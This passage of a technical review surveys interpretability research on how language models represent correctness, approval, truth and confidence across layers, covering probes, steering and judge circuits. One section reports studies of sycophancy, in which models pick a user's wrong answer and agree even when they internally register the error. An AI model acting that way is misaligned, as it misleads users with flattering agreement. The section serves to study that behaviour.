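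### Prepared answers in eleven models

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied answers to questions rather than statements. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with prepared right and wrong answers. They gave the model a question and an answer, read the last token's activations at every layer, and trained a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones. No question appeared in both the training and test data.

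| Model | Layers | Best layer (counting from 0) | Relative depth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 11 | 100% | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 23 | 100% | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 35 | 100% | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 8 | 56% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 28 | 16 | 61% | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 15 | 62% | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 12 | 46% | 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28 | 20 | 75% | 0.94 |
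| Mistral-7B | 32 | 23 | 75% | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 16 | 53% | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 32 | 69% | 0.95 |

Correctness was most readable at the last layer in the three GPT-2 models and at 46% to 75% depth in the other eight models. The GPT-2 models differ from the others in size, and they are also base models, while the others have had instruction training. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate the effects of size and instruction training. Among the eight newer models, the best layer does not get steadily earlier or later as size increases.

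The peaks are also fairly broad. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.59 at the first layer to 0.92 at layer 16, and was still 0.87 at the last layer. The scores for this model varied by about 0.03 between test splits, but layer 16 is also where Poulis and colleagues found the general truth direction ahead of the polarity direction in the same model. The results of two experiments on quite different material therefore agree on the middle of the network, to within a few layers.

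Choosing the best of many layers inflates AUROC scores, but not nearly enough to explain values above 0.9. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, the best layer's single truth axis had an AUROC of 0.938 with the real labels and an average of 0.588 with shuffled labels.

It is less certain how well these probes detect correctness in general. When Cho and colleagues applied probes trained on TruthfulQA to three other sets of questions, the average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66. On a fourth set, HaluEval, it was below 0.5, although probes trained on HaluEval were nearly perfect. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were almost perpendicular, with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.08. Training on several datasets raised the average on the three other sets to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the newer models. The table therefore gives the best layer for separating right from wrong answers in TruthfulQA,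 which may not be the best layer for other datasets.

Cho and colleagues tested whether surface features could explain their probe's results. A probe that used only the answer's length scored 0.54, and the original probe still scored 0.926 on unseen questions when they put phrases such as "Simply put" before the answers. But they didn't include a text-only baseline that uses the answers' words, and results on HaluEval suggest that one is needed. A probe on the smallest GPT-2 scored 0.977 there, and one on Qwen2-7B scored 0.984. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and is unlikely to be able to answer nearly as many questions correctly as a model more than fifty times its size, so its probe probably detects something about how HaluEval's wrong answers are written.

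### Steering with the correctness direction

Cho and colleagues tested whether the direction influences what Qwen2-7B writes by adding it to the residual stream at every token while the model answered 617 questions that they had not used to find the direction. They steered at layer 20, where the probe worked best, with strengths from −5 to +5. The error rate was 0.61 when they pushed towards "incorrect" and 0.52 when they pushed towards "correct", a difference of 9.1 percentage points. Random directions changed the rate by 0.8 points, and directions perpendicular to the learned one changed it by 0.3.

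The 9.1 points are the difference in error rate between the two steering extremes. The error rate without steering was 0.56, so steering improved on the normal model by about four points. Across six models, the difference between the extremes ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. The smallest effect, in Gemma-2-2B, is hard to tell from noise: the learned direction moved the error rate by 2.8 points, while the perpendicular control moved it by 4.5 points the opposite way.

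The scoring was also crude, counting an answer as correct if it shared more words with TruthfulQA's right answers than with its wrong ones. Cho and colleagues steered each model only at its most readable layer, so the experiment supports a causal role for the direction there but doesn't show which layer is best for steering.

### Answers the model writes itself

All the results in the table come from prepared answers. Cho and colleagues tried to repeat the test with answers that Qwen2-7B wrote for 300 TruthfulQA questions, but did not report a score. Their two automatic judges, a word-overlap rule and Qwen2-7B itself, often disagreed about which answers were right.

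They avoided the problem with CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, where the chosen letter is simply right or wrong. At layer 20 of Qwen2-7B, their detector had an AUROC of 0.957 on 242 prepared answers and 0.688 on 199 answers that the model had chosen itself. (Both figures are for CommonsenseQA. No comparable pair exists for TruthfulQA.)

Part of the drop probably occurs because many of the prepared wrong answers are ones the model would never choose, so a detector that picked up only whether the model favours an answer would already do well. Asking Qwen2-7B whether the answer was right gave an AUROC of 0.925 on prepared CommonsenseQA answers, slightly better than the 0.914 that Cho and colleagues' detector reached in the same comparison. When the model picks its own answers, it favours all of them, so that clue loses most of its value. The detector may also have transferred badly from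 one kind of text to the other, and a single test on one model cannot separate these causes.

Two other papers give reasons for caution about using probes to predict whether a generated answer is right. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that a baseline using ten features of the answer text matched or beat probes on the activations. It also reports that rough automatic rules for labelling answers as right or wrong could create an apparent signal that persisted on new tasks. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations from early in a model's reasoning helped to predict whether its answer would be right, but added little across questions once the prediction accounted for each question's difficulty. A probe can therefore score well by recognising difficult questions. The activations could still separate a right answer from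 a wrong one to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain.

Probes sometimes pick up more than can be read from the model's output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* describes a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model is given a candidate for the ant's final position. Wrong candidates could be identified only by following the moves. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and a measure taken from the model's output scored 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow silently, the probe fell to 0.58 and the output measure to 0.54.

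### Correctness, or the model's opinion of it

Models usually judge correct answers to be correct, so a probe trained to detect correctness could be detecting the model's judgment instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two by collecting cases where they disagree. In one example, the model gave a probability of 0.86 that 197 was the right answer to "What is 14 × 14?", when the right answer is 196.

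Lu had four models answer maths questions and questions about which actor played a character in a film, eight times each. For each question, Lu kept one right and one wrong answer and asked the same model to judge whether each was correct. Lu then kept only the questions where both judgments were confident. Lu took the activations from the last token of the answer, before the request for a judgment, so the probe could not simply read the "Yes" or "No".

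The models differ greatly in how readily they approve of their own answers:

| Answer | Model's judgment | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Llama-3.1-8B, films |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 2,139 | 927 |
| right | wrong | 168 | 1,853 |
| wrong | right | 1,719 | 293 |
| wrong | wrong | 588 | 2,487 |

Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 84% of its maths answers, including most of the wrong ones, while Llama-3.1-8B rejected 78% of its answers about films, including most of the right ones. The two middle rows show the cases where the model's judgment conflicts with correctness, which are right answers it rejects and wrong answers it endorses. A direction that represents correctness should rank the rejected right answers higher, while one that represents the model's judgment should rank the endorsed wrong answers higher.

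Lu built a standard correctness direction by subtracting the average activation of wrong answers from that of right answers, without using the model's judgments. Lu then tested the maths direction on films and the films direction on maths, which gave eight tests across the four models. In all eight, the direction ranked the wrong but endorsed answers higher, with an AUROC for that reversed order between 0.567 and 0.874.

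Next, Lu estimated a separate direction for each property from the average activations of the four groups:

opinion = ½[(right, endorsed − right, rejected) + (wrong, endorsed − wrong, rejected)]

correctness = ½[(right, endorsed − wrong, endorsed) + (right, rejected − wrong, rejected)]

In the same eight tests, the opinion direction predicted the model's judgment with an AUROC of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.167 to 0.441, worse than chance (0.5) in every test.

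It may seem odd that a direction built to track correctness should rank answers backwards. Lu's model of the activations suggests how it can happen. Suppose that being right adds a · c to the activations and being wrong subtracts it, while the model's approval adds b · j and its disapproval subtracts it, where c and j are directions of length one and a and b are positive. Along c, the average score of right but rejected answers, minus that of wrong but endorsed ones, is then

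2a − 2b · cos θ

where θ is the angle between c and j. If opinion has three times the effect of correctness and the cosine is 0.5, the result is 2a − 3a = −a, and the order reverses. So the activations can contain real information about correctness even when the correctness direction fails on every conflict case.

Lu's results for all four groups support this. Among answers to the same question, correctness raised the score along the transferred correctness direction, but the model's own approval raised it two to four times as much. The one clear exception to the overall pattern came when Lu trained and tested within maths on Llama-3.1-8B, where the correctness direction ranked the conflict cases properly, with an AUROC of 0.693. The other seven tests within a single subject had AUROCs below 0.5.

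Both directions were near chance in the early layers and gradually separated through the middle and late layers. Lu summarised the results over a band from 40% to 80% depth to avoid picking a favourable peak. All but the last-layer peaks in Cho and colleagues' table fall inside that band, so the model's judgment of its answer is also readable at the depth where correctness is most readable.

Other results suggest that correctness probes detect more than the model's opinion. On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues' detector scored 0.929 in Qwen2-7B, while asking the model whether the answers were right scored 0.477. *Grounding Probes* (2026) found a similar gap when testing whether models could recognise claims in other models' text that a source document did not support. Probes on four models scored between 0.879 and 0.894, while the same models scored between 0.418 and 0.728 when asked directly.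 A probe that detected only what the model would say would be unlikely to outperform the model by this much.

These findings are compatible if the probes use different clues in different settings. A probe trained and tested on one dataset can use anything that separates right from wrong there, including the wording. Those clues often disappear on a new subject, as the poor transfer from TruthfulQA suggests, leaving opinion. This explanation would also help explain why asking for a verdict made Poulis and colleagues' probes transfer better, but it has not been tested directly. Lu used simple differences between averages, and a probe trained on many subjects might isolate correctness better.

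Lu's conflict cases were deliberately selected from questions that a model answered both rightly and wrongly, with confident judgments each time, so they cannot be used to estimate how often correctness and opinion diverge in ordinary use. "Opinion" is also a loose label, since the model's approval might reflect an assessment of the answer, its familiarity, or a tendency to stand by whatever it has written. The broader possibility that one axis covers both agreement with claims and approval of things needs separate evidence.

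### The token and the models tested

Poulis and colleagues measure at the full stop that ends a statement, Cho and colleagues at the last token of a prepared answer, and Lu at the last token of an answer that the model wrote itself. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, question whether the last token is the right place to measure. "The city of Riga is in Latvia." becomes true or false at "Latvia", and a probe at the full stop relies on attention to carry the result one token further. Some of the depth measured at the full stop may therefore come from the extra layers needed to move the judgment there. None of these studies compares the best layer at one token with the best layer at the other.

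When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied last-token probes to whole sentences in 16 models, the probes' scores dropped sharply. The probes gave confident true-or-false labels at words such as "the" and "city", before the sentence had claimed anything. They also labelled statements about invented places, such as the city of Staakess in Marbate, as true or false, although a model cannot know anything about these places. A probe that could choose among the tokens and had a third category for such statements performed better across sentences and subjects.

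For answers that a model writes itself, the choice of token also determines what a probe can detect. At the last token of the prompt, a probe can only detect signs that an error is likely, while at the last token of the finished answer it can assess the answer itself. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tests both positions because earlier studies disagree about which carries more information.

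These studies mostly tested small models. Poulis and colleagues used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad 3 to 14 billion, Lu 7 to 14 billion, and Cho and colleagues up to 14 billion. Only Bao and colleagues tested a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. Its gap between true and false statements, relative to the spread within each group, was largest at layer 33 of 80. That is roughly 40% of the way through the model, about the same relative depth as layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Bao and colleagues trained probes only at that layer, so they did not measure where a truth probe works best in the larger model.

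## Approval and agreement on a shared axis

A probe trained to find correct answers may instead detect the model's opinion of them. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue more broadly, in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, that language models represent what is good and what is true along one direction, which they call the valence-assent axis. Valence is how positive or negative something is, and assent is agreement with a claim. Their experiments show that valence and assent overlap, but the two directions are less alike than the headline figures suggest, and some of the overlap could come from a tendency of the models to answer affirmatively.

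### One judgment in two answer formats

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-14B, a 48-layer model, and 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." In one format the model replied A for support or B for oppose. In the other it gave a rating from 0 (complete opposition) to 9 (complete support). Lu and colleagues recorded the residual stream at every layer for the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.

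They didn't train a probe. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most:

first principal component = the direction v, of length one, that maximises Var(v · h)

Here h is the recorded vector. The method uses no labels, so v need not be related to approval. But Lu and colleagues derived it from 134 statements chosen so that the model supported about half and opposed about half, which makes support versus opposition a large source of variation. At layer 28, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and a statement's position along it correlated with the model's final decision at 0.892. No other component's correlation reached 0.3.

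The correlation with the decision rose with depth and stayed high in the later layers, while the similarity between the component found with letters and the one found with ratings peaked at 0.761 in layer 28. So the judgment is clearest in the late layers by the first measure and at about 60% depth by the second, although the model, token and statements are the same. A likely reason is that late layers prepare the reply. Producing "A" and producing "8" require different directions, so the two components can become less similar even as each correlates more strongly with the decision.

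Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison in eight models and picked a layer in each near the peak of agreement between formats. The chosen layers lie between 42% and 74% of the way through the models, with a mean of 59%. These depths only approximate the peaks, because bands of neighbouring layers scored similarly and pilot steering experiments also favoured the chosen layers. Across the five Qwen models, which range from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the chosen depth does not consistently rise or fall with model size.

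### How closely "good" matches "true"

Lu and colleagues found an axis for valence by asking the model whether each of 80 words, such as "gain" and "loss", was positive or negative, and taking the first component of the model's activations. They found an axis for simple truths in the same way, by asking whether each of 100 statements about the order of letters in the alphabet was right or wrong.

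In Qwen2.5-14B, the words' positions along the valence axis correlated with their positions along the judgment axis at 0.964. For the letter statements, positions along the truth and judgment axes correlated at 0.995. Lu and colleagues also compared the directions of the axes, and the similarity to the judgment axis was 0.556 for valence and 0.640 for truth.

Two fairly different directions can produce almost identical scores if the activations vary mostly along one of them. Suppose the difference between "right" and "wrong" adds R times as much variance along the truth axis as the noise adds in any direction, and the judgment axis has a cosine similarity of c with the truth axis. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then

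c · √((R + 1) / (c²R + 1))

With c = 0.64 and R = 100, this gives a correlation of 0.993. With R = 1,000, a cosine of 0.3 would give 0.995. The high correlations therefore show that both axes separate the statements in the same way, but they are weak evidence that the two directions coincide. The cosine similarities of 0.556 and 0.640 show that the directions partly overlap, since they are far above what random directions would give in a space with thousands of dimensions.

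The table gives the vector similarities for all eight models. The last two columns show how well the judgment axis predicts each model's own replies to the letter statements, and how well it predicts which statements are true.

| Model | Depth of chosen layer | Similarity to valence axis | Similarity to truth axis | AUROC, model's replies | AUROC, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74% | 0.617 | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.719 |
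| Mistral-7B | 45% | 0.327 | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.887 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 0.684 | 0.660 | 0.986 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 0.555 | 0.382 | 0.969 | 0.748 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 0.677 | 0.511 | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60% | 0.556 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 0.473 | 0.526 | 0.978 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66% | 0.595 | 0.606 | 0.938 | 0.999 |

In seven of the eight models, the axis predicts the model's reply better than it predicts the truth. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B answered only 51% of the letter questions correctly, which is about chance, yet the axis predicted their replies perfectly. For most of these models, the axis therefore tracks what the model is about to call right. The exception is Qwen2.5-72B, which answered 78% correctly even though its activations ranked nearly every true statement above every false one.

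### Steering along the axis

Lu and colleagues then added the judgment axis to the residual stream at layer 28. Although they had derived the axis from value statements, adding it also shifted the model's verdicts on whether news headlines were positive or negative. This worked when the model answered with the letters M and N and when it gave ratings, and it worked in all eight models. When the model had to choose between two words with no other context, adding the axis moved it towards the positive word in pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect" (a regression coefficient of 0.80), but had no detectable effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana" (0.03).

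The push also changed the model's written reasoning. When steered towards the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it described how the animals differ when pushed towards "no" and their shared classification when pushed towards "yes". In open-ended arguments about debatable claims, 66.7% of the reasoning was sound at the strongest push towards opposition, compared with 36.7% at the strongest push towards support. Pushing towards support may have made the reasoning worse because some of the claims were conspiracy theories or pseudoscience.

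All these tasks require an evaluation or a choice. Lu and colleagues predict that the axis will have little influence on a question like "3 + 8 = ?", where the model has nothing to endorse or reject. Testing this prediction would be a useful way to check whether the axis is separate from factual content.

### Could it be a tendency to say yes?

In the letter format, A always meant support. M always meant a positive headline, and 9 was always the favourable end of the rating scale. The positive end of the axis therefore coincides with both approval and an affirmative reply.

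Some simple versions of this objection fail. An axis that encoded only the letter A would probably not change ratings or make the model choose M over N. A preference for the option listed first can't explain the ratings either, because those prompts mention opposition before support. The word pairs contained no question that the model could answer with yes, and Lu and colleagues balanced the order of the words. A general tendency towards favourable replies is harder to rule out, because every task that defined an axis ended in either a favourable or an unfavourable verdict.

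Such pulls exist in models' behaviour. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, presented 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The prompts varied independently whether the question said "approve" or "oppose", which option came first, and which label stood for which reply. Let d be how much more often a model endorses a course of action when "yes" endorses it than when "no" does. A consistent model has a d of zero. With "yes" printed first, d splits exactly into two parts:

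d(yes first) = ½[d(yes first) − d(no first)] + ½[d(yes first) + d(no first)]

The first part is the effect of position and the second is the effect of the word. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, d was −0.91, of which −0.21 came from position and −0.70 from a pull towards the word "no". GPT-5.6-Luna looked nearly unbiased, at −0.08, but when Huang used neutral letters and balanced their meaning and order, it showed a pull of +0.42 (on a scale from −1 to 1) towards affirming whatever the question proposed. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that an earlier group of models leaned the opposite way, towards "no", whether that meant agreement or disagreement.

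The same kind of crossed prompts could test the valence-assent axis. For a model that supports legal abortion, the starting question could be "Do you support legal abortion?", with A for yes and B for no. The table shows how the model's score along the axis should change under three interpretations.

| Change to the prompt | Axis encodes the letter | Axis encodes saying yes | Axis encodes approval of legal abortion |
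|---|---|---|---|
| A now means no | reverses | unchanged | unchanged |
| "support" becomes "oppose" | reverses | reverses | unchanged |

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, ran a control of this kind on a different direction, one in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current attempt at a task is going well. After the model had worked on competition maths problems, they asked whether its answer was correct, and "yes" scored higher along the axis than "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, "no" scored higher. Steering upwards likewise made "yes" more common for the first question and less common for the second. Neither result fits an axis that only tracks the word "yes". They read the axis at layer 21 of 36, close to the average depth that Lu and colleagues report. The result may not hold for the valence-assent axis.

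### Separating the judgment from its format

People increasingly use language models to grade other models' text, but the grade can depend on the requested answer format. Gemma-3-12B, for example, rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such contradictions in five models and five tasks, including grammar, restaurant reviews and preferences between answers.

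They paired prompts that deserved different ratings and estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the difference:

importance ≈ (sender's activation on one prompt − its activation on the other) · gradient at the receiver

The gradient measures how a small change at the receiving component would alter the expected rating, the probability-weighted average of the possible ratings. Feldhus and colleagues traced one set of connections for ratings and another for category labels such as "Yes" and "No". They call the overlap the Latent Evaluator and the parts specific to each format Task Formatters. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in ratings. For the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, those 200 came from about 1.46 million candidates.

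The shared part lies mainly in the mid-to-late layers, and the formatters are typically attention heads in late layers. This fits the divergence between letters and ratings after layer 28 in Qwen2.5-14B. However, the shared part and the formatters aren't always in separate layers. In Gemma-3-12B, the three attention heads that served both formats on the grammar task were in the last three layers (45, 46 and 47).

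To test whether the evaluator carries the judgment, Feldhus and colleagues copied its activations from a prompt that deserved a high rating into a yes-or-no prompt that deserved a "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this produced the positive label at least 99% of the time on four tasks and 66% of the time on restaurant reviews. In the other four models, it worked less than half the time in 16 of 19 model-task combinations. Feldhus and colleagues think it failed because the formatters did not accept the copied activations. They acknowledge that the activations could instead be specific to ratings, although steering a single direction inside the evaluator shifted ratings in cases where copying all the activations failed. The evidence that the same judgment is used across formats is therefore strong in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the other four models.

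The evaluator is not fully separate from factual knowledge either, since some components that matter for judging evidently matter for recall too. The original abstract of *Judge Circuits*, from May 2026, described disabling the evaluator as "preserving world knowledge" in some models. The later version claims only that this harms knowledge less than disabling equally many random components. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling the evaluator lowered accuracy on clinical questions from 78% to 48%, while disabling random components lowered it to 20%. In Gemma-3-12B, however, disabling the evaluator lowered accuracy from 79% to 18%, while disabling random components lowered it only to 56%.

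Huang avoided the format in another way, by letting models state their decisions in their own words and having a second model classify them. Classifiers from two model families agreed in 99.3% of the cases that both scored, and the median correlation between the resulting positions and the models' numerical ratings was 0.87.

### Several kinds of good

Approval may itself mix several kinds of judgment. For *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote sentences in which moral goodness varied independently of grammar, or of the price of an object in the background. People's ratings of moral goodness and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), while Qwen2.5-7B's had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 for grammar, and gave one about paying for clean water 9.29. Bad grammar, however,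 hardly affected its moral ratings.

In the activations, the overlap depended on the layer. Sentences' positions on Qwen2.5-7B's moral and grammatical directions correlated most strongly at layer 21, at 0.75. For morality and price, the correlation was 0.37 at layer 9 but −0.80 at layer 17, where morally better sentences tended to score as cheaper. Layer 17 is next to the layer that Lu and colleagues chose for the judgment axis in the same model. Even if approval and truth overlap there, that doesn't imply that every kind of "good" points the same way.

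These directions affect behaviour. When Cho, Li and Leshinskaya reversed the moral component in Qwen2.5-7B's activations, the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Removing the component did not reliably have this effect, and they could not explain why.

### When a user's opinion wins

Sycophancy means agreeing with users even when they are wrong, so agreement can conflict with the facts a model recalls. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects and added a remark such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option. The models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference, but the models agreed less often when the opinion was in the third person ("they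 believe").

To find the layers involved, they applied the logit lens at each layer and scaled the four options' scores:

decision score of an option = (its score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The options are scored from 0 for the weakest to about 1 for the leading one. In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the right answer nor the user's option had a clear advantage in layers 1 to 10. Runs with and without the user's opinion separated around layers 16 to 19. The right answer pulled ahead in runs without the opinion, while the user's option pulled ahead in runs with it and dominated from about layer 19, or 59% depth. The right answer never built a strong lead in the runs with an opinion, so the user's view seems to keep the model's own answer from emerging rather than overturn it later.

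For comparison, the general truth direction in this model was ahead by layer 16, and Lu and colleagues picked layer 13 for the judgment axis. That order is consistent with a judgment that forms in the middle of the network and then shapes the choice of reply. But the logit lens tends to detect information late, so the method may explain part of the gap.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much the opinion changed the predictions overall. This change grew sharply only in the final layers, though the paper gives two locations for Llama's peak, layer 23 and layer 32. At layer 32, they inserted activations from runs without an opinion into runs with one, which cut agreement by 36%. Since layer 32 is the last, this result is weak evidence about where the sycophancy began.

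A model may represent a user's error even when it agrees with the user. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) ranked attention heads in twelve models by how strongly they responded to a user's false belief and, separately, to false statements. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads appeared in both rankings. Disabling the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed (69% to 70%). These heads appear to help the model avoid agreeing with errors it has detected, but it can judge statements without them.

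Pandey found that the direction for agreement on matters of opinion was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.14. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) found that the directions for giving in on facts and giving in on opinions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B but −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, a probe trained on factual cases had an AUROC of only 0.61 on opinions, compared with 0.92 for one trained on opinions. Lu and colleagues also found their weakest similarity between judgment and truth in Llama-3.1-8B.

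Differences in prompting may explain much of this disagreement. Lu and colleagues always asked the model for a verdict and read activations at the token just before it. Pandey contrasted prompts that differed in content, and Baez and colleagues read activations after a finished reply. Poulis and colleagues had already found that asking for a verdict shifts the truth direction and helps probes transfer between subjects. The shared axis could therefore reflect how the model prepares a verdict more than goodness or truth as such. If so, the judgment and truth axes should be less similar when the same model reads the same statements without having to judge them.

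## Confidence before and after an answer

Models can also assess their own knowledge, and researchers use the word "confidence" for several quantities that can differ. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times, with random sampling, and it answers "Canberra" five times and "Sydney" five times. One measure of confidence is how much the sampled answers agree. Another is a probe's prediction of that agreement from the model's activations before it writes anything. A third is the confidence the model states when asked, which might be 95% even though its answers are evenly split.

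Timing matters too. As *CALIBER* (2026) points out, confidence before an answer estimates whether the model will solve the question, while confidence afterwards estimates whether one particular answer is right:

before = P(correct | question)

after = P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

A model could reasonably estimate a 30% chance of solving a hard puzzle and then, after finding a solution that checks out, a 95% chance that the solution is correct. Measurements taken before and after an answer could peak at different layers simply because they measure different things.

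### Predicting disagreement from the question

Ghosh and colleagues measured agreement, a probe's prediction of it and stated confidence in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Three of their six question sets test recall: PopQA questions about popular subjects, PopQA questions about obscure ones, and SimpleQA, a set of short questions designed to be difficult. The other three contain maths: GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, and the easier and harder levels of a set called MATH. They took 500 questions from each set, sampled ten answers to each question, and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. In its simplest form, this measure is

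semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ · ln(pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of answers with meaning k. Ten identical answers give 0, and an even split between Canberra and Sydney gives 0.69. A question counted as "inconsistent" if its entropy was above the median for that model and question set. The probes had to predict this label from the last token of the prompt, before the model generated anything.

Onset averaged 7% depth for recall and 28% for maths. The table breaks this down for the 24 combinations of model and question set that passed the validity checks. The last column gives the number of combinations in which the probe at onset beat a text-only baseline.

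| Question set | Onsets (% depth) | Mean | Probe beats baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, popular | 5, 5, 5 | 5% | 0 of 3 |
| PopQA, obscure | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5% | 1 of 4 |
| SimpleQA | 5, 5, 15, 15 | 10% | 1 of 4 |
| GSM8K | 30, 40, 60, 60 | 48% | 4 of 4 |
| MATH, easier | 5, 5, 40, 45, 50 | 29% | 3 of 5 |
| MATH, harder | 5, 5, 5, 15 | 8% | 2 of 4 |

The label measures consistency, and a model that wrongly answers "Sydney" ten times is perfectly consistent. Being able to predict the label early therefore doesn't show that the model already represents whether it can recall the fact. Predicting correctness is a separate task, which is also partly possible at this stage. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), probes for correctness reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt.

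A more serious problem is that the text-only baseline matched or beat the onset probe in 9 of the 11 recall combinations. For the instruction-trained 7-billion-parameter model on obscure PopQA questions, the baseline scored 0.788 and the probe 0.697. A question's wording can easily reveal the label. If a model answers consistently about capitals but guesses at film directors, the word "director" is enough to predict disagreement.

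At 5% depth, a 28-layer model has applied only one layer. The last token has received information from the rest of the question only once, so its vector may hold little more than a weighted mixture of the words. Hochman and colleagues found that two other models had to process a subject to average depths of 14% and 22% before they could answer. At 5%, the model has probably not yet recalled an answer to be confident about.

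Deeper layers seem to add information beyond the baseline. At its best layer, the probe beat the baseline by 0.04 to 0.13 in all 11 recall combinations. Choosing the best of 21 depths on at most 100 questions inflates those margins, but they are better evidence of self-assessment than the early onsets.

Much of the gap between recall and maths may reflect how well a question's wording predicts the label, rather than a difference between recall and reasoning. The baseline reached 0.65, the threshold for an onset, in 18 of the 24 combinations. Of those 18, 14 had an onset at 5% depth, and none of the other six did. On GSM8K the baseline scored only 0.50 to 0.63, so the wording of those problems predicts the label poorly, and a probe can reach the threshold only after the model has computed something more useful.

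### The planned test and the later one

Ghosh and colleagues preregistered their test, which used only five depths and required the 95% interval for the gap to exclude zero. The gap was 13.6 percentage points, with an interval from 2.3 to 27.3, so the result met that criterion. But the onsets were measured coarsely, and an exact permutation test, which shuffles the labels "recall" and "maths", gave p = 0.052.

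The sweep of 21 depths, which used a stricter rule for an onset, gave a larger gap of 21.3 points (interval 9.7 to 33.1, p = 0.004). It measured the same generated answers more precisely, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the researchers designed the sweep and its rule after they knew the first result.

GSM8K contributes a lot to both results. In the planned test, two GSM8K combinations had onsets at 75%, and dropping them reduced the gap to 6.1 points. In the later sweep, leaving out GSM8K reduced the gap to 12.6 points, with an interval whose lower bound is 1.3. Almost all of the remaining gap comes from the easier MATH problems. The harder ones have a mean onset of 8%, nearly the same as recall, although one of the four onsets in that mean is based on so few questions that Ghosh and colleagues treat it as noise. The harder problems have earlier onsets than the easier ones,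 the opposite of what we would expect if multi-step reasoning delayed the signal. Ghosh and colleagues have no confirmed explanation.

### The confidence a model states

Ghosh and colleagues asked for stated confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the third, a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer −2, and a pass 0. Formats that measure the same thing should rank questions similarly, but the rank correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing, all far below the minimum of 0.60 set in advance.

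The numbers were also nearly always high, with seven in eight at 90 or above. Under the points system, a model with a probability p of being right gains from answering whenever

p − 2(1 − p) > 0, or p > 2/3

A model that is 90% sure should therefore never pass, but the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. Since a change of format alters the ranking this much, it makes little sense to look for a single layer that holds stated confidence.

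Stated confidence can still look good on a standard measure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) · |accuracy − average confidence|

On 842 questions with all three signals, stated confidence (taken from the five labels) had the lowest error, at 0.037, compared with 0.050 for the probe and 0.070 for agreement among sampled answers. Only 28% of the answers were right, so assigning 28% confidence to every answer would give an error of zero without helping anyone decide which answers to trust. Resolution, however, measures how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Agreement had the highest resolution, at 0.064, compared with 0.052 for the probe and 0.032 for stated confidence.

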